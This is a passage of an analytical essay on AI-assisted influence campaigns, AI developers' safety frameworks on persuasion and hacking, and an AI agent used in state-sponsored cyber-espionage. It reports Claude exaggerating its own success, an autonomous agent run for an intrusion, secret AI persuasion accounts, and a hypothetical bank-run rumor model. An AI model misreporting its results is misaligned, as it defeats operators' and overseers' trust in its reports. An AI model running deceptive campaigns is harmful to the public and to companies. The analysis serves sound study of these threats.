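Two campaigns described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, fit his account. One, from Russia, tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They also used it to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted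 Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. People did much of the other work. The operators ran a supposed research institute, and its Latin American employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, wrote most of what it published.

Some of the fakes spread. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) describes an audio clip in which a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it.

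The operators also said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, a Polish site picked up the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on Bandera's admirers. The deception relied on a fake email address and a message to schools, both of which the operators could have created without AI.

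OpenAI rated this campaign 5 on the Breakout Scale, the highest rating it had given. The scale runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts, not whether it changed anyone's mind. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their own reports are poor evidence of success too.

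The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles, mainly about the war between the United States and Iran, and to draft pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished almost 100 of the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2.

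AI can produce comments like these at almost no cost, but they drew very little attention. The articles usually had to be approved by an editor. OpenAI reports a similar pattern across the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years. Operations that got material into real news outlets tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

AI did help with the editors, however. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that it gave the Iranian operators authentic-sounding language, which such an operation would have struggled with much more a few years ago. This is the best evidence in these cases that AI made a campaign more effective, not just cheaper.

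OpenAI has faced a rumor much like the one about Tarn. In 2026, accounts linked to a campaign from China falsely claimed on X that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI rated the activity 1 because most of the posts got little or no visible response and it found no genuine account with a large following that had shared the claim. OpenAI was both the target and the investigator, so its rating deserves some caution. CyberScoop also reports little evidence that this campaign, or a related one against American data centers, got much attention outside its own network.

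### Can a campaign run itself?

The claim that AI can replace the people behind a campaign has the weakest support. In both of the October cases, human operators directed the work and used AI for parts of it. OpenAI wrote that the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", though AI made some of the work easier. Another Russian campaign, exposed by OpenAI in August 2026, promoted a supposed expert institute based in Israel. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, observes that the campaign used AI-written posts but no dramatic deepfakes or large bot network. It built something that looked credible and then sent people to it.

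Clients can also hire experienced people. *BlackCore’s Influence Operations for Hire* (2026), from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, examines an Israeli company that builds fake profiles, amplifies content and reports the results to its clients. In Angola, BlackCore trained government employees and supervised them as they launched an influence operation. Press reports have also linked the company to campaigns around the French municipal elections of March 2026. AI could lower the costs of a business like this, but the training in Angola suggests that skilled staff still matter.

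The best 2026 evidence on automated accounts, an experiment by La Gatta and colleagues, showed that these accounts can be hard to identify. But the experiment ran on a small, purpose-built network, where the bots did not have to compete for attention with everything else on the internet.

Published cases cover only the operations that somebody caught. OpenAI mainly sees what people do with its own models, and operators can use other models. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a campaign that looked like the work of a marketing company and used other companies' AI tools to make videos. Linvill thinks the Russians were caught partly because they wrote their reports with ChatGPT. A more careful group could run a free model on its own computers, where OpenAI couldn't see how the group used it.

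The known cases may therefore overrepresent careless operators and understate how much a skilled one can automate. But a campaign that reaches millions of people is likely to attract journalists and fact-checkers, so very successful campaigns should be harder to miss than failures.

### A hypothetical run on a bank

The following example is hypothetical. Someone wants to start a run on a sound bank that holds $5 billion in deposits, and spreads a rumor that it is about to fail. A rough estimate of the number of customers who withdraw their money is:

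customers reached × share newly convinced × share of those who act

Suppose 20,000 customers read the rumor, it convinces 3% of them, and a tenth of those, or 60 people, withdraw their money. The 3% corresponds to the persuasion effect. In the table, only one number changes at a time.

| Change | Customers reached | Newly convinced | Share who act | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 3% | 10% | 60 |
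| AI writes 100 times as many posts, but the same customers see them | 20,000 | 3% | 10% | 60 |
| AI makes the message twice as persuasive | 20,000 | 6% | 10% | 120 |
| National news outlets repeat the rumor | 400,000 | 3% | 10% | 1,200 |

In this example, the extra posts achieve nothing because the campaign already has enough text but too few readers. In practice, repetition might convince a few more people, and some of the new posts would find new readers, but the gain would be far less than a hundredfold.

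The formula also counts only newly convinced people who act, but the petition experiments suggest that a message can have more effect on the behavior of people who already agree with it. If 2,000 of the 20,000 readers were already nervous about the bank and the rumor pushed 1% of them to withdraw their money, that would add 20 people. This group would also grow with the size of the audience.

Cheap production could still matter if it let the attacker try many different rumors. Suppose each has a one in a thousand chance of reaching the national news. Ten attempts would give the attacker about a 1% chance of at least one success, and a thousand attempts about 63%. This is a better argument for Blackbird.AI's position than the number of posts alone. But these figures hold only if the attempts are independent, and they might not be, because editors and platforms would probably become suspicious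 long before the thousandth rumor.

A few large withdrawals can also do a lot of damage. If each of the original 60 customers withdrew $10,000, the bank would lose $600,000, which would hardly affect it. If they were finance chiefs who each withdrew $10 million of their company's money, the bank would lose $600 million, or 12% of its deposits, and other customers might rush to withdraw their money when they heard about it. The attacker would then need to reach only a few dozen of the right people, perhaps in a private group for finance executives, and could write those messages by hand.

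Share prices can be similarly sensitive because they depend on the investors trading that day. A rumor that persuades a few large shareholders to sell can lower the price even if most people never hear it. In the Farmland Partners case, a single false report lowered the price.

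## How serious do AI researchers and laboratories think the risk is?

Researchers disagree about what limits AI-assisted campaigns. Sceptics think the main obstacle is that few people want or notice the material, and that AI does little to change this. Others expect networks of AI accounts to win people's trust over time, and some worry more about the companies that run popular chatbots than about anonymous accounts. The leading AI laboratories worry more about hacking than persuasion, though one in Shanghai is a partial exception.

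### Is attention the limit?

In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They wrote that false stories were already cheap to produce and were read mostly by a small minority who went looking for them, so most additional stories would go unread. Simon and Altay updated the argument in 2025, after a year of major elections that many commentators had expected AI to disrupt. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they found little sign that AI had changed the results, and argued that voters are hard to persuade and that every message competes with many others. The "yet" in the title suggests that larger effects are still possible.

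This view fits the operations OpenAI has caught, in which mass-produced comments drew few replies. It is harder to reconcile with the experiments in which a chatbot moved opinions by several points, unless attention is as scarce outside the laboratory as the sceptics expect.

The best-known warning is *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, which Daniel Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues published in *Science* in January 2026. It describes groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep their own identities and memories, work toward a shared goal and adapt to the responses they get, with little human supervision. The researchers' main fear is that a swarm could create a false consensus by making a fringe opinion look popular within a community. People judge what is normal or true partly by what others seem to believe.

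This partly answers the sceptics, because a swarm would not rely on strangers noticing its posts. The rumor about Tarn, the invented payroll company, took hold in the nurses' Facebook group. An AI account that had chatted there about shifts and childcare for six months would already have an audience when it mentioned missing wages.

The main question the two sides would need to settle is whether AI accounts can earn that sort of trust at scale. The *Science* article is mostly a forecast, though one field test gives it some support. In 2025 the moderators of a Reddit forum, r/changemyview, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly run AI accounts there for months. According to the researchers' draft, the accounts changed people's minds several times as often as human users did. But the forum exists for people who want their views challenged, and the researchers decided not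 to publish after the moderators and users objected.

Others see the danger in the chatbots themselves. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed in 2023 that a writing assistant with a built-in opinion about social media shifted both what participants wrote and what they said they believed afterward. They concluded that the opinions built into such tools need monitoring. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed at once because the answers were odd, but a slight slant in answers about a bank or a brand of baby food would be much harder to spot.

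The sceptics' objection does not apply to this third view, because people who ask a chatbot a question are already paying attention. The suspect is also the chatbot's owner rather than an anonymous outsider.

### How OpenAI treats persuasion and hacking

Large AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's framework used to cover persuasion as well as cybersecurity, but OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025.

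OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which the company defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused the same harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria but did not say which ones it failed.

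Several of the criteria look difficult to meet. Governments ran large propaganda campaigns long before 2021, and the effects of such campaigns usually build up slowly. The financial threshold is also so high that even the $78 billion a year that Blackbird.AI attributes to narrative attacks would fall short of it.

Manipulation is also hard to measure. Two of the nine automated persuasion tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared come from OpenAI. In one, a model plays a con artist and tries to talk another model into donating money. In the other, it tries to get another model to say a codeword without noticing. Tests of rational argument gave moderately similar results for which models were most persuasive, but the results of manipulation tests resembled neither those nor one another. A company that wanted to set a threshold for manipulation would have to choose which test to rely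 on.

OpenAI argued that many persuasion risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and moved its own work on persuasion into its rules for how models behave, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Those investigations produced the reports on Russian and Iranian operations.

Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the revised framework as a whole, with some praising its clearer categories. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* to "dropping persuasion entirely". He also thought, more generally, that developers were wrong to guard only against dangers they can spell out in detail. That worry is fair for persuasion, because a new danger might be hard to measure until it had done damage.

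Persuasion returned in May 2026 in a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules. The framework's bar for severe harm is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It covers "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference. It sets out three tiers of hacking ability, but it has none for manipulation, which OpenAI calls "exploratory". The company thinks watching how people use a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. This makes sense for influence operations, because the same paragraph can be honest advertising or covert propaganda depending on who posts it and under what name.

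OpenAI (2026) says the older framework is still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. Its November *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses the categories of biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

OpenAI's concern about hacking has since grown a great deal. In September 2026, its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had promised to revise the company's framework again, citing hacking ability and the difficulty of containing its models during training.

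### Google, Anthropic and the Shanghai AI Laboratory

By contrast, Google's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a new threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, based on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. A model would cross it if someone could misuse the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm.

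The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps the manipulation threshold but calls it exploratory. It recommends the same level of protection against theft for a model that crosses this threshold as for one that crosses the hacking threshold, but for different reasons. Google expects automated defenses and changes in society to limit the hacking damage from a stolen model. It expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly and thinks that social defenses could work.

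Google's definition concerns changes "over the course of interactions with the model", so it fits a manipulative chatbot better than a fake account whose posts people scroll past. The company's research also focuses on chatbots. In a study described by Google DeepMind (2026), researchers recorded participants' attitudes, randomly assigned them to a group without AI or to a chatbot they had steered more or less explicitly, and then measured their attitudes and behavior. They also examined both how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds. These can differ, as when a model is good at manipulation but rarely attempts it.

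Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but left them out of the company's commitments, because Anthropic thought the ability was not yet well enough understood. The policy also set no firm threshold for hacking, though it listed the subject as under investigation. Anthropic has since added specific defenses against hacking. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes automatic blocks on Anthropic's most capable models for requests such as ransomware development. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits developers of the most capable models to assessing harmful manipulation.

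The Shanghai AI Laboratory has come closest to ranking persuasion above hacking. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) judged models against "yellow lines" (early warnings) and "red lines" (intolerable risk). Most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion because they could influence people effectively, but none crossed it for hacking. No model crossed a red line.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, in a 2026 update by Liu, Yu and colleagues, found that newer reasoning models were considerably better than earlier ones at persuading other language models. It also tested a defense that makes models harder to persuade, which reduced shifts in their opinions by up to 62%. A model has no savings and no friends to ask for advice, so these results are weak evidence about how a customer would react. The laboratory's relatively mild 2025 assessment of hacking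 is also out of date now that Astra exists.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than a hundred experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, assessed the evidence much as most of the laboratories did. It concluded that AI-generated content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments, and that people had used AI for manipulation in the real world, but not yet widely. Its findings on cyberattacks were firmer. Criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in their operations, although the experts could not say whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

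### From an AI-run intrusion to an AI-run campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Anthropic's model Claude to carry out most of a cyber-espionage campaign. *The RAV3N Report* discusses the case under the heading "AI Has Become the Operator" and argues that the same abilities "can be applied to narrative manipulation". AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, would write propaganda, test different versions on different communities and keep the ones that spread.

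Guru and colleagues compared one hacking group with others among 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The group used 30 known hacking techniques, above the median of 16 but no more than some low-risk accounts used. It differed from the others in the software it had built around Claude, which let the model go from one stage to the next and decide what to do without waiting for a person. An agent that can plan this way could also run a campaign against a company, keeping two hundred invented people consistent with their past posts and answering replies at any hour for months.

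But the group was an exception. Of the 832 accounts, 69% used AI to develop malicious tools, while only 54, or 6.5%, used it to move through a network they had already entered. Most attackers still used AI mainly for preparation, much as the Russian and Iranian operators used ChatGPT to draft and polish. This may be changing, as the share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year it studied to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the increase.

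The bigger difference is the feedback an agent gets. During a break-in, it finds out within seconds whether a password works or a file opens, and can try something else if not. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its success, for example by claiming to have login details that did not work. The operators could discover this by trying them. They would have no similarly direct way to check an agent's claim that it had shaken public confidence in a bank.

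Views, shares and replies arrive quickly, but they measure only attention. An agent that learned from them might just get better at attracting attention, for example by writing jokes about banks. Even signs of a real effect can mislead, because in the petition experiments the chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures.

Small improvements would also be hard to detect. Suppose an agent tests two versions of a bank rumor, and one convinces 3% of readers while the other convinces 3.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the agent would need about 53,000 readers for each version and would have to know whether each reader believed the rumor. If the second version convinced 6%, about 750 readers for each would be enough. Trial and error could therefore find a much better message with fairly few readers, but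 fine-tuning one would take a larger audience than most of the known campaigns have had.

Some goals of an influence campaign have results that can be checked. A platform either suspends an account or leaves it up, and the bots in La Gatta and colleagues' experiment learned to avoid detection by trial and error. An editor either accepts an article or rejects it. Someone who has bet against a company's shares can watch the price after publishing a false report, although prices also move for other reasons. Blackbird.AI's inference is more convincing for these goals than for changing public opinion of a company.

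### Companies and executives as targets

This debate mostly leaves out companies as victims. Schroeder and colleagues write about democracy, and OpenAI's definition of harmful manipulation mentions elections, public opinion and democratic processes. The thresholds for harm also exclude nearly everything that worries a single business. The market value Farmland Partners lost after the false report, for instance, was far below even OpenAI's lower threshold of $1 billion. Blackbird.AI is right that such a loss can be a disaster for the company, whether or not it counts as a danger to society.

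The company is also right that threats to executives deserve attention, but its main example is poorly chosen. *The RAV3N Report* lists the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive among the attacks of 2025, although the shooting took place in December 2024, and says that "threat actors used narrative campaigns to identify targets, inflame tensions, and justify violence." The company's summary names no false story that led to the shooting, and many people who expressed anger at health insurers afterward were describing their own refused claims. Monitoring that sort of anger might pick up threats against an executive, but this would be ordinary protective work, useful whether or not there was a disinformation campaign.

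In the same summary, Blackbird.AI describes a shift "from content to networks", in which the accounts and communities that carry a story matter more than any single post. This is close to Schroeder and colleagues' view, and it partly supports the sceptics, since it means that producing more text is not enough. The networks Blackbird.AI describes consist of accounts, communities and platforms, and it does not discuss what chatbots tell customers about a company in private.

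Blackbird.AI's argument also doesn't treat companies as possible manipulators. Small firms paid for many of the flattering fake articles in the SEC's cases, and in the e-book experiment, the chatbot steered readers on the seller's behalf. Customers might call such a chatbot an attack, but a retailer that paid for it would have little reason to.
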